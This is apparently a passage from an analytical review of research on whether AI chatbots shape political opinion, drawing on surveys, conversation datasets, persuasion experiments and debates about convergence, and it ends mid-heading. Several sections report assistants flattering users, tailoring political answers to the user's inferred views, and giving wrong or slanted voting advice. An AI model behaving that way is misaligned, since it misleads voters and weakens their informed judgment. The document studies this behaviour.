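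Katz's test, however, was whether other people think the leader competent, and most Americans don't think assistants are competent on politics. *Where Americans Get and Trust Political Information* (Shin, 2026) used a Washington University survey of 2,954 people from October 2025. Only 12 percent trusted political information from chatbots most of the time or more, compared with 20 percent for social media and 37 percent for traditional media. More than half almost never trusted political information from chatbots. *Trust in ChatGPT for political information consumption* (Chen, Deng and Ahmed, 2026) found, though, that frequent users of ChatGPT trusted it more on politics. Using it may build trust, or people who already trust it may use it more.

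Skeptics have some reason for doubt. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) described a Forum AI test in which nearly 36 percent of answers about elections from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok contained at least one factual error. But friends who talk about politics also make mistakes. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that it was important to consider the alternative, since few voters will spend hours researching candidates in a county clerk's office. He said he would have recommended an ordinary internet search over an assistant a year earlier, but that the tools have become more accurate.

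Opinion leaders in Decatur influenced others only on particular subjects, but people consult an assistant about nearly everything. *Will News Find Them With Generative AI?* calls this universality, and points out that people who already use an assistant for other things don't have to go anywhere else for news. People may also trust an assistant somewhat more on tax policy because it was right about a recipe, though that is only a guess.

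An assistant fails the "who one is" criterion for opinion leadership. Followers want to resemble a leader, and presumably few people want to resemble ChatGPT. An assistant also doesn't belong to the user's church, union or party, so the user can't take its answer as a sign of what people like them think.

Assistants may also benefit from having no party. In Shin's survey, 22 percent of Republicans, 20 percent of independents and 19 percent of Democrats had used a chatbot to get political information in the past week. Trust in traditional media differed much more by party, at more than half of Democrats and about a quarter of Republicans. An assistant can therefore reach people who would dismiss a partisan newspaper or the other side's clergy. But trust in chatbots was equal across the parties only because it was low in all of them, at about one in ten.

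Katz's third mark of an opinion leader, whom one knows, requires the leader to be within reach and to have outside contacts. Assistants are within reach. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that about half of American adults use them and about a quarter do so daily. Web search also gives assistants something like outside contacts. But they are not part of the user's social circle, so disagreeing with one doesn't put a voter's standing at risk, as disagreeing with a friend can.

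An assistant also responds only when asked, while a friend can bring up the election over dinner. This matters because Lazarsfeld's team thought personal influence worked partly by reaching people who avoided political news. The German researchers surveyed 1,461 people before the European elections of June 2024 and found that few used generative AI for politics. Those who did tended to be more interested in politics, trust the news more and already follow more of it. In 1940 such people would have been likely opinion leaders. If they repeat what an assistant tells them, it could influence people who don't use it, but it would still depend on them to reach anyone who avoids the news.

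Some people come across AI-written political information without looking for it. Of 682 people Shin surveyed who had got political information from a chatbot that week, only a third said they had been using it to look for information about politics. Search engines also place AI-written summaries above their results. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports another Pew survey, in which 77 percent of adults said they come across these summaries at least sometimes. A language model chooses and words their contents, though not in a conversation, and they reach people who never open an assistant.

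### How many people ask about politics

Estimates of political use vary widely, mostly because pollsters ask different questions. In spring 2026, for example, Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) asked 1,000 adults whether they ever used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, while Change Research's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* asked 1,892 registered voters about their plans for the coming election. Pew asks a similar question about news every year, and Haner's *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (2026) reports the latest answers.

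| Survey | Date | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shin | October 2025 | Got political information from a chatbot in the past week | About 20% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026 | Use chatbots to get news | 13% |
| Verasight | April 2026 | Use chatbots at least occasionally to inform themselves about politics | About 44% |
| *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* | May 2026 | Plan to seek political information from chatbots (registered voters) | 15% |
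| Haner | August 2026 | Get news from chatbots at least sometimes | 15% |
| Van Green | October 2026 | Are using chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% |

The highest and lowest figures are compatible because they count different uses. Someone who once asked an assistant to explain a court ruling is included in Verasight's 44 percent but not in Pew's 8 percent. Shin's figure also falls to about 7 percent of adults when limited to people looking for political information, which is close to Pew's figure for the elections a year later.

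The share of Americans who get news from chatbots at least sometimes rose from 9 percent in 2025 to 15 percent in 2026, and the share who never do fell from 75 to 65 percent. Among adults under 50, 11 percent ask chatbots about the midterms, compared with 4 percent of older adults. Yet only 1 percent of Americans prefer chatbots to other ways of getting news. Most people who use assistants use them to supplement other sources, as they would a well-informed friend.

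### What people ask for

Surveys depend on what people remember and are willing to report. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) instead examined what people typed in 4.30 million conversations from three public datasets.

- WildChat has 3.18 million conversations from April 2023 to July 2025. They come from public ChatGPT services whose users agreed to let researchers release their conversations. Politics came up in 3.3 percent.
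- LMSYS-Chat has 991,000 conversations from April to August 2023, most of them from a website where people compare models. Politics came up in 3.9 percent.
- ShareChat has 129,000 conversations from April 2023 to October 2025. Users of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Perplexity and Claude had made them public through share links. Politics came up in 18.7 percent.

Across all three, 3.9 percent of conversations contained at least one political message. Zu defined politics broadly, including questions about how a welfare benefit works and requests to draft a complaint to a public agency. Language models classified the messages, and the main one agreed with human coders on 85 percent of 3,000 test messages. It more often mistakenly counted borderline messages as political than missed political ones, so 3.9 percent is more likely to be too high than too low for these conversations. For a rough comparison,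 Zu cites Meta's estimate that political content made up about 6 percent of what Americans saw in their Facebook feeds in 2020.

Most political messages were practical. In about 65 percent, users asked for information or an explanation, in 13 percent for help with writing, and in 12 percent for help with a document, such as a summary or translation. Users expressed an opinion or made an argument in only 9 percent. Elections made up 4.8 percent of political conversations in WildChat, compared with 18.7 percent for policy and legislation and about the same for government services.

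Zu concludes that an assistant is an intermediary between citizens and public life, and only to a small extent a public square. This fits the opinion-leader view fairly well, because someone who asks what a bill would do leaves the choice of facts to the assistant and may have no settled view that would help them resist its emphasis. Only 8.2 percent of WildChat's political conversations contained an explicit opinion from the user. But an assistant has little to frame when it translates a letter from the tax office. Conversations about policy and legislation, where framing would matter more, made up only about 0.6 percent of all WildChat conversations, and those about elections less than 0.2 percent.

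OpenAI reported that ChatGPT users were sending about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. Even if only 1 percent of those were political, a deliberately cautious guess, ChatGPT would have been answering 180 million political messages a week.

People also turn to assistants when the news is dramatic. Zu compared WildChat conversations just before and after the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump on November 6. Among American users, the share of political conversations in which the user took a position rose by 8.5 percentage points, and the share with emotionally charged language rose by 6.4 points. Users in other countries showed no clear change in either. Position-taking rose just as much in political conversations that were not about the election. Moving the cutoff six hours earlier still produced a rise, probably because users were already reacting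 to the returns that night, so the timing is less exact than the design suggests.

People sometimes talk to an assistant about politics as they might to a friend, when their feelings run high. But Zu did not examine the assistants' replies and cannot tell whether any of these users changed their minds. The datasets also do not represent users in general. People who agree to release their conversations may keep politics out of them, and people who share a conversation publicly may do so because it is political. Much of the material also predates current assistants. LMSYS-Chat ends in August 2023, and WildChat's services ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

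The political share of WildChat conversations also varied by region, from 2.3 percent in North America to 5.8 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. Assistants may matter more where reliable news is scarce or censored, though the people who use such a service in those places are probably unusual. According to Zu, the Reuters Institute's cross-national surveys for 2026 also show that use of assistants for news is uneven and largely practical.

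### Voting advice in the 2026 midterms

The November 2026 midterms were the first since assistants came into wide use. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT instead of a friend or relative. When he remarked that it had once refused to discuss politics, ChatGPT replied that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could investigate the candidates by criteria he chose. He later told it that he usually voted Republican but not for candidates from Trump's movement.

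An opinion leader can influence voters without recommending a candidate, simply by comparing them. When Johnson raised immigration, ChatGPT listed several positions taken by the sitting Republican senator, Shelley Moore Capito. It had found less from the challenger, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and avoided assuming that she held the usual Democratic positions. That was careful, but it gave a voter who leans left on immigration a much fuller picture of Capito than of Fetty Anderson. Velez expects current tools to benefit candidates who are more vocal. If so, assistants could share a tilt toward whoever has published the most, whether on the left or the right.

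The tilt would matter most in minor races. Several voters told NPR that they relied on assistants for contests with little news coverage. Voters in those contests would have few other cues, so a single fact might decide their vote.

Johnson also thought ChatGPT was "a people pleaser." Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that an assistant might select material that supports a user's existing leanings, leaving the user more confident but not better informed. Bennett and Manheim similarly expected that human opinion leaders would now mostly reinforce what their listeners half believe.

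Some assistants gave voting advice. The day before the election, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting facts about voting wrong. Demand for such advice was limited. In the Pew survey, 40 percent of those using chatbots for election information, or about 3 percent of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for. Verasight found that 63 percent of adults were uncomfortable using a chatbot to help decide between candidates. These surveys and news reports show that some voters sought and received advice, but they don't measure how many voted differently as a result.

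### One slant or ten thousand

Suppose a country has 10,000 local opinion leaders, each with the same number of followers. A leader's slant is the number of percentage points by which they raise or lower their followers' support for a party. The slants are independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points, so leaders commonly shift their followers' support by several points in either direction.

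Across the whole country these effects nearly cancel. The average of n independent slants has a standard deviation of σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of a single slant. Here that is

5 / √10,000 = 0.05 points.

If one assistant with a slant of only 1 point replaced all the leaders, it would move each user less than a typical leader would. But it would move every user in the same direction, so support for the party would shift by 1 point nationally, about 20 times as much as before. An evenly divided electorate would split 51 to 49. The company could also reverse the slant with one update, far faster than anyone could change the slants of 10,000 leaders.

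The comparison is generous to the opinion-leader view in at least three ways. Human leaders are not independent, because they read the same newspapers and belong to the same parties. If ρ is the correlation between any two leaders' slants, the standard deviation of the average becomes

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With a correlation of 0.04, this comes to 1 point, the same as the assistant's shift. A national party or a popular newspaper could easily produce a correlation that small.

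The example also assumes that every voter uses the assistant. If it reached only the 8 percent of adults who used chatbots for information about the midterms, a 1-point slant would move the country by 0.08 points, hardly more than the independent leaders would. If it reached the 20 percent in Shin's survey, the shift would be 0.2 points. The argument from reach is therefore stronger as a forecast than as a description of 2026.

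Finally, different users may get different answers. *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*, a *New York Times* article by Hsu, reports on MIT researchers who have been studying how assistants answer election questions. The researchers thought it too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias. If an assistant moved each user 1 point further toward the side the user already favored, the shifts would cancel out in an evenly divided country and leave the two sides further apart. The example works only if assistants show the same slant with most users and users adopt some of it, and both conditions have to be measured.

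### Whether an assistant is only a medium

One could still object that an assistant is a medium, not an opinion leader. In Bennett and Manheim's one-step flow, media reach individuals directly with messages tailored to them, and a person who types a question into ChatGPT is using a company's product directly. The *Sun* had millions of readers and may have changed many of their votes, but we can explain that influence without the concept of an opinion leader.

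The best reply to Bennett and Manheim's one-step model is that an assistant stands between the news and the user. It rarely originates news and instead passes on a selection of what others have published, much as opinion leaders did with radio and print. It also answers the user's own question and can change its argument when the user objects, as a friend can. Bennett and Manheim were thinking of campaigns that decide whom to target and what to tell them. When someone asks an assistant an ordinary question, the user starts the conversation and nobody has prepared a message for that user. An assistant that a campaign ran and steered would fit the one-step model much better.

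This reply is only partly convincing, because newspaper editors also select and interpret material from elsewhere. An assistant differs from a newspaper only in that it converses with its users. Harff and colleagues classify opinion leaders by status and personal communication, and on both features an assistant resembles an influencer. It has a mass audience, and unlike an influencer, it can reply to every member at length. But it has no life of its own to share, and its audience comes to it through a company's product. Whether it counts as an opinion leader therefore depends partly on how broadly one defines the term.

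If an assistant is just another medium, people who read its answer on a printed page should change their minds as much as people who ask the question themselves and argue back. If it works as an opinion leader does, the people who converse with it should change their minds more.

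## The case that assistants pull users toward expert opinion

If one company's assistant gives millions of people similar answers, the political effect depends on which views those answers favor. The British philosopher Dan Williams argues in his essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion* (March 2026) that they mostly favor the views of experts. The journalist Dylan Matthews made a related argument earlier that year in *Pro-social media*. Both accept that assistants could move a great many people in the same direction, but they think this would probably be an improvement on social media.

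### Williams's argument

The argument starts with the effects of social media. Williams (2025), in *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy*, argued that social media let people bypass the editors and broadcasters who had kept many popular beliefs out of public debate, so beliefs that were already common became visible and respectable. The more usual explanation is that algorithms that reward attention spread sensational falsehoods, which then corrupt public opinion. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes a later essay in which Williams counts xenophobia, conspiracy theories and "quack science" among the beliefs that social media made visible, and adds that politicians found it easier to mobilize people around them.

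The next step in the argument is that AI companies have more financial reason than social media platforms to provide accurate information. A platform earns as much from a false post as from a true one if people look at both for equally long. An AI company mostly sells help with work, and in Vox's *AI could reverse social media's worst consequence* (2026), Eric Levitz points out that a law firm won't pay for a model that gets case law wrong. A company would find it hard to make a model that is careful for lawyers but careless for voters. Williams adds that false or dangerous answers can bring lawsuits and bad publicity.

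This commercial incentive gives good reason to expect accurate facts, but weaker reason to expect balanced framing. Customers punish errors that they notice and that harm them, and an answer about the minimum wage that discusses job losses before poverty is unlikely to do them such harm. The incentive also depends on the business model. Levitz notes that a company losing the competition for business customers might try to hold consumers' attention instead, and flattery could do that better than accuracy.

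Williams also thinks assistants can deliver expert opinion better than experts do. A model can address one person's particular doubt about a vaccine and answer follow-up questions without getting tired or annoyed. Human experts who correct the public often seem condescending, and giving way to them can feel humiliating. A user who concedes a point to an assistant in private loses no standing. Being outside the user's social circle makes an assistant a weaker opinion leader in Katz's sense, but it may help the assistant here.

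As evidence, Williams points to research in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories. In the best-known experiment, published in 2024, believers became less sure of their theories and stayed that way. But the researchers had instructed the model to argue against each person's theory, so the experiment doesn't show how an assistant behaves without such instructions.

According to Hvylya's *Philosopher Explained How LLMs Could Undo the Damage of a Decade*, Williams calls the thesis "highly speculative" and says that his own extensive use of assistants is the main reason he believes it. He also expects the effect to be limited. According to Hvylya's *Anti-Social Media*, he thinks bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would probably do much more to reduce right-wing populism than any change in the media.

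### Matthews on converging media

Matthews divides communication technologies into those that push people's pictures of reality apart and those that bring them together. The printing press pushed them apart by spreading Protestant ideas and letting scholars compare contradictory texts. American network television brought them together. In the mid-1960s, 90 percent of the televisions in use at dinnertime were showing one of three newscasts, which relied on similar official sources. Matthews expects assistants to work more like television. Companies train them on much the same text, and a model that knows nothing about its user behaves basically the same way for everyone.

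Matthews's main example is Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI. In January 2026 an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, and Musk claimed that she had tried to run people over. When X users asked Grok about the video, it answered publicly that she had not. Matthews reports that Claude, GPT and Gemini models gave similar answers.

Roper objects that AI companies have replaced media companies as gatekeepers, with even less interest in challenging the powerful. Grok shows that owners can change what a model says. After an update in July 2025, it called itself "MechaHitler". Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok changed significantly as politics in Washington shifted. Levitz replies that political bias is hard to add without making the product worse at everything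 else, and the July update was certainly a commercial embarrassment. But this argument works best against crude changes, and a government that controlled every major assistant, Levitz's worst case, would not have to worry about customers leaving.

The economics writer Noah Smith, in an essay republished by Asia Times, describes a study in which Renault and colleagues collected about 1.67 million fact-checking requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. The two assistants agreed on 52.6 percent of the posts that both rated, and on 13.6 percent one called the claim true and the other called it false. In a sample of 100 posts, Grok's replies on X matched human fact-checkers' ratings 54.5 percent of the time, while the fact-checkers matched each other 64 percent of the time. Versions of Grok that the researchers queried directly did about as well as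 the humans.

These figures support a weaker claim than Matthews's example does. The two assistants contradict each other on one post in seven, so they are not giving the public a single picture of reality. But people mostly ask for checks on disputed claims, and professionals disagree about those too. Grok also faulted Republican posts more often than Democratic ones, despite Musk's efforts to make it less "woke". In a related experiment with 1,592 Americans, the assistants' fact-checks changed beliefs about as much as professional ones do.

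Smith gives another reason to expect convergence. A Democrat who talks politics with friends mostly hears from Democrats, but an assistant is trained on text from both parties, so its answers should be closer to the national average. This prediction differs from Williams's, although people often conflate the two. Expert opinion on vaccines or climate change is far from the midpoint of public opinion, so an assistant that followed the experts would pull many people away from the middle, while one that followed the average would understate the experts' conclusions. Smith himself notes that making people's beliefs more alike does not necessarily make them more accurate.

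### Burn-Murdoch's simulated users

In March 2026 the *Financial Times* published a test of these ideas. In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, the data journalist John Burn-Murdoch compared assistants' positions with tens of thousands of answers from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans. According to Hvylya's *Grok Nudges Right, GPT Nudges Left*, each assistant discussed 61 topics from the survey with simulated users, repeating each topic several times. Half of these users gave no information about their politics, and the other half had personas based on the beliefs of real Americans. Burn-Murdoch matched simulated users to assistants using YouGov polling on which assistants each party's supporters prefer.

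Grok guided conversations toward the center-right. GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek guided them toward the center-left, all by about the same amount. Grok would therefore push most people to the right and the others would push them slightly to the left, but all four would pull hardliners on both sides toward the center. This remained true on average when the assistants had information about the user's leanings. The assistants also almost never agreed with conspiracy theories about rigged elections or vaccines and autism, which are more widely believed among people who post on social media than among the general public.

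The test compared assistants' answers with the American public's views. It did not measure any real user's opinion, so the "nudge" is an inference about what would happen if people moved toward the assistants' answers.

Some moderation at both ends would follow from almost any fixed position. Suppose views run from 0 on the far left to 100 on the far right, and a conversation moves a user a fraction k of the way toward the assistant's position, a. A user who starts at x ends at

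x + k(a − x).

If the assistant's position (a) is 45 and users move a tenth of the way toward it (k = 0.1), a user at 10 moves to 13.5 and a user at 90 moves to 85.5. Both become more moderate, and the distance between them falls from 80 to 72. If a is 30 instead, they end at 12 and 84, which are also 72 apart. Hardliners on both sides become more moderate in either case, so their moderation is not evidence that the assistant's position is correct, or even central.

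The result changes if the assistant's position, a, depends on the user. An assistant that took a position of 5 with the first user and 95 with the second would leave them at 9.5 and 90.5, slightly further apart than before. Burn-Murdoch's personas were meant to test for this, and he still found convergence. Two other studies found more adjustment to the user. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that changing contested terms reversed the side a model took in 16.9 percent of matched pairs for open-weight models and 4.2 percent for closed ones. *AI Pandering* (2026) found that ChatGPT and Grok adapted to ideologies that users had only implied.

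The scale is also open to dispute. *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, argues after an exchange with Burn-Murdoch that the survey questions were designed to bring out differences between Democrats and Republicans, and that the far-left end of the scale was roughly where Barack Obama stood. If so, some of the apparent pull away from the fringe is a pull away from ordinary Democratic positions. The post also argues that each assistant's slant matches its owner's preferences. Grok fits that explanation well, but DeepSeek fits it less well because its Chinese owners have no obvious reason to share the politics of OpenAI and Google.

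### DeliberationBench

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), an experiment with real people released the same month, tested whether assistants change opinions in the same direction as deliberative polls do. In a deliberative poll, organizers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. The citizens discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree with one another, then answer the survey again. The changes in their answers are a rough guide to how the public's views would change if people had time to study the subject.

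Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Six topics were political, including taxes, benefits, voting rules and energy, and six were about how chatbots should behave. They recruited 4,088 Americans online and randomly assigned each person to a topic and to one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. About three-quarters discussed their topic, and the rest chatted about travel as a control group. The political conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

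These were close to ordinary answers. The system prompt's only instruction was to keep the model's name and maker secret. But participants started with an editable message asking the model to be a discussion partner while they explored their own views, which is more reflective than what most people type.

About 44 percent of those who discussed a topic said the conversation had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 on the political questions and 1.30 on the questions about chatbots. These averages cannot be compared directly with the much smaller effects of bishops and presidents, because they count movement in both directions and can be large even when the net effect is zero. Some movement would also occur without a conversation, since people answer the same question slightly differently the second time. The shifts were still significantly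 larger than in the control group, though modest compared with those in experiments where researchers told a model to persuade.

For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues then compared the average change after conversations with that in the original poll. The two were positively correlated for the political questions (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01). The control group showed no such correlation (p = 0.46 and p = 0.26), so using a chatbot or answering twice does not explain it. The correlation also held within groups defined by party and by initial opinion. The low p-values indicate that the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but they do not measure its strength, which noise in both sets of data would cause the study to underestimate.

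This is the best evidence for Williams's view, because real users moved in roughly the direction that people move when they study an issue and hear from experts. But this could also be because the people who write briefing materials and the companies that train assistants share an outlook and move people toward it. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that experts must choose what goes into the materials and that nobody can do this neutrally. They also left out immigration because relevant facts had changed since the poll, so the test omits one of the issues on which Williams thinks experts and the public differ most.

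The six models had similar effects, with no significant differences after correction for the number of tests. This seems to conflict with Burn-Murdoch's finding about Grok, but the experiment could easily have missed moderate differences because only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model.

The results on polarization count against Matthews's view. If conversations with assistants had moved everyone part of the way toward one fixed position, opinions would have drawn closer together. Instead, the standard deviation rose by 0.11 points on the political questions and 0.10 on the others. In the original deliberative polls, it fell by 0.13 points. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but barely changed after the conversations (+0.03, p = 0.71).

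Average opinion can still move in the expert direction while opinions spread out. If supporters of a proposal go from 7 to 9 and opponents stay at 3, average support and the distance between the two sides both increase. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might be responsible, but they did not test this. Assistants may not have increased polarization at all, since the difference from the control group was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The experiment showed no sign of the depolarization that Burn-Murdoch's simulation predicted.

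### Whether convergence would be good

Even Matthews gives assistants only "one cheer". He describes the agreement that network television produced as limited and slanted. In 1961 CBS fired the correspondent Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favor of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation in the South. A few years later, the same views were acceptable on air. *From Arse to Elbow* argues similarly that some opinions now on the fringe will turn out to be right, and that assistants will make them harder to hear by favoring conventional wisdom.

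In Hvylya's *LLMs as New Intelligence Bureaus*, Williams compares assistants to the expert bureaus that the journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago to supply citizens and officials with facts. He grants that Lippmann trusted experts too much, that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong", and that society could suffer if people came to think more alike. But he argues that people should compare assistants with the sources they would otherwise use, since someone who stops asking ChatGPT about vaccines is more likely to watch a podcast than read a medical journal.

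That defense is convincing when a question has a factual answer and the alternative is worse. But a mistake on a podcast reaches only that podcast's audience, and other podcasters attack it. If the experts are wrong and every major assistant repeats their mistake, it reaches nearly everyone, and fewer people are likely to notice it.

The case is less convincing when the disagreement is about values or interests. Economists can estimate how many jobs a $15 minimum wage would cost and how many workers would earn more, but they have no special authority on how many lost jobs would be too many. A nurses' union and a group of restaurant owners could accept the same estimates from the same assistant and still have good reasons to vote against each other. The political scientist Henry Farrell, in Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, describes democracy as a struggle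 over power and resources, which good institutions can moderate but disinterested debate cannot replace. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics*, which he wrote with Hahrie Han, criticizes accounts of democracy in which "cool reasoning replaces the jostle of politics."

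## The case that assistants change few minds

Skeptics doubt that assistants will have much influence on political opinion. They argue that few people seek out political content, and that those who do already have opinions. They also argue that assistants adapt to their users' politics, which would leave most opinions unchanged. Williams and Matthews, by contrast, expect assistants to influence a great many people, as do researchers who see assistants as new opinion leaders.

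### Limited exposure

In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Brendan Nyhan, Jennifer Pan and colleagues argue that fears about AI persuasion are probably exaggerated. They expect most people to keep consuming little political news even if nearly everyone uses AI, and they think lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will remain hard to produce. Yamil Velez, one of the paper's four authors, also thinks assistants are now accurate enough to help voters research candidates. These views are compatible because assistants can help the few people who use them for politics without changing public opinion nationally.

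In 1992, the political scientist John Zaller distinguished between receiving a political message and accepting it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) point out that most experiments on AI persuasion measure only acceptance, because the researchers pay people to read the message or hold the conversation. The effect on the public will be much smaller than in these experiments if few people have such conversations.

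People who do ask about politics may also be harder to persuade, because they tend to follow it already. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) offers some evidence that familiarity with a topic makes people harder to sway. Participants used AI-supported search to learn about ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates instead of picking one. The researchers slanted the results for or against it, which strongly affected participants' attitudes, though less so among those who had come across ranked-choice voting before.

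That result also shows where the exposure argument is weakest. Most Americans have a view on abortion, but few have one on a county bond measure, and several of the voters NPR interviewed used assistants for such minor contests. Nyhan and colleagues also make exceptions. They think AI will help groups with few resources produce political material and monitor what others are doing, and they warn that governments that control AI development could build their preferred narratives into the technology.

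### The cost of a persuaded voter

Chen and colleagues tried to measure the exposure problem in dollars. They began by comparing an assistant's persuasion with a person's. In an experiment with 5,198 people, some chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was instructed to argue that undocumented immigrants should qualify for in-state college tuition. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, or an unrelated video. The chat and the teacher's video each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later.

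A second experiment, with 5,267 people, compared a newer Claude model with real campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds. It covered three issues and included a conservative argument against a $15 minimum wage. The assistant again did no better than the ads, and it did slightly worse on one of the two measures.

To estimate the cost of persuading one person, Chen and colleagues divided the cost of reaching someone by the effect on that person:

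cost per persuaded voter = cost per person reached / effect.

If a conversation costs $2.50 and raises support by 5 points, gaining one supporter takes 20 conversations and costs $50. The 5 points in this calculation are the effect that remained after five weeks.

They then recruited people for conversations in three ways. An ad on Meta's platforms that offered no payment cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations. An ad offering $1 for a chat produced 102 conversations for about $264 in advertising and gift cards. The third way was through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Running the model added only about 5 cents per conversation.

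| Method | Cost per person reached | Assumed effect after five weeks | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ad that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Conversation, unpaid Meta invitation | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Conversation, paid Meta invitation | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Conversation, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports that the published version in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* gives nearly the same range, $48 to $75. "Persuaded voter" is a loose term here, because the experiments measured support for policies, not how anyone voted.

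The assistant's apparent advantage depends on a pessimistic assumption about ads. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an ad's experimental effect would survive in real life, where viewers aren't paid to watch. The median answer was 14 percent, but the calculation uses the lowest, 1 percent. At the median, the ad would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the conversations. The calculation also assumes conversations keep their full experimental effect. If they kept half, their cost would double to between $96 and $148. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both assumptions, and they noticed that people recruited through Meta engaged less readily than those on Prolific.

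One paper concludes that traditional methods are easier to scale. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a campaign that reached all of them would gain around 5,500 supporters. YouTube estimates that a month of ads could reach 42 million people, which would gain the campaign 21,000 supporters.

On Meta, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the paid invitation wrote at least two messages to the assistant, or fewer than 1 in 100. At that rate, showing the invitation to 130 million adults would gain about 57,000 supporters. That is more than the YouTube campaign, but the invitation would reach three times as many people, so the two methods gain about the same number per person reached. The Meta estimate may also be too high, since a university placed the ads and people tend to trust universities more than campaigns.

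Newer models may change some of these figures. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven models on two issues and found that the models shifted attitudes more than standard campaign ads. Doubling the persuasiveness of a conversation would halve the cost of each persuaded voter, but the campaign would still have to get people to start talking. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* argues that cheap chatbots will matter anyway because they let poorly funded campaigns compete. Campaigns spent $1.9 billion on online political advertising in the 2024 election cycle. A candidate with little money might gain more from a cheap chatbot than one who can already afford ads.

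These costs all apply to a campaign that has to find an audience. OpenAI and xAI already have one, and pay nothing extra to recruit a user who asks about a ballot measure. The cost study is therefore good evidence that campaign chatbots will struggle to reach voters, but it provides little evidence about assistants people already use. For those assistants, the exposure argument depends on how rarely users bring up politics.

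### Following the user

The second argument for small effects is that even when someone does ask, a sycophantic assistant takes its position from that person, so it can reinforce their opinion without changing it. An opinion leader, by contrast, moves followers toward a position that doesn't depend on theirs.

Such an assistant can push people on opposite sides further apart without changing average opinion. It might also leave their positions unchanged but make them more certain. An experiment that measured only average support would miss both effects.

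Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, tested whether ChatGPT's answers change when it can infer a user's politics. They gave it opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programs and vaccination that are typical of Republican or Democratic voters, without naming a party. They either entered these opinions as custom instructions or discussed them with ChatGPT until its memory feature saved them. Then, in new sessions, they asked eight questions not directly about those subjects.

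ChatGPT's answers followed the politics it inferred, with more about the economy and local concerns for the Republican persona and more about democracy and global concerns for the Democratic one. Its answers to a user with no stated views most resembled its answers to the Democratic persona with custom instructions. However, eight questions are a small sample, and ChatGPT's answers vary somewhat by chance. The memory feature was also slow to pick up some of the opinions. Repeating the statements up to ten times added nothing to memory, and the first entry on abortion appeared only after eight messages of discussion. A user who rarely talks politics may give ChatGPT little from which to infer their views.

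Later studies found the same tendency in other models. *Framing the Narrative* described the user to each model as either liberal or conservative and measured the model's answers on a five-point scale. Between the two descriptions, answers differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna, and up to 1.48 for open-weight models. The user's race, gender, age and education made little difference. *Artificial intelligence acts as an 'ideological chameleon' and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026) reports that all 21 models in a Brazilian study shifted toward the user's politics.

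*AI Pandering* found that chatbots ended up agreeing with the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations. The chatbots also recommended different news sources to liberals and conservatives. But the users were language models instructed to persuade the chatbot, and each ended the conversation when it judged that it had succeeded or never would. Real users seldom push so hard, and few of the political conversations in WildChat, a dataset of real chatbot conversations, contained an explicit opinion.

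### Whose arguments models adopt

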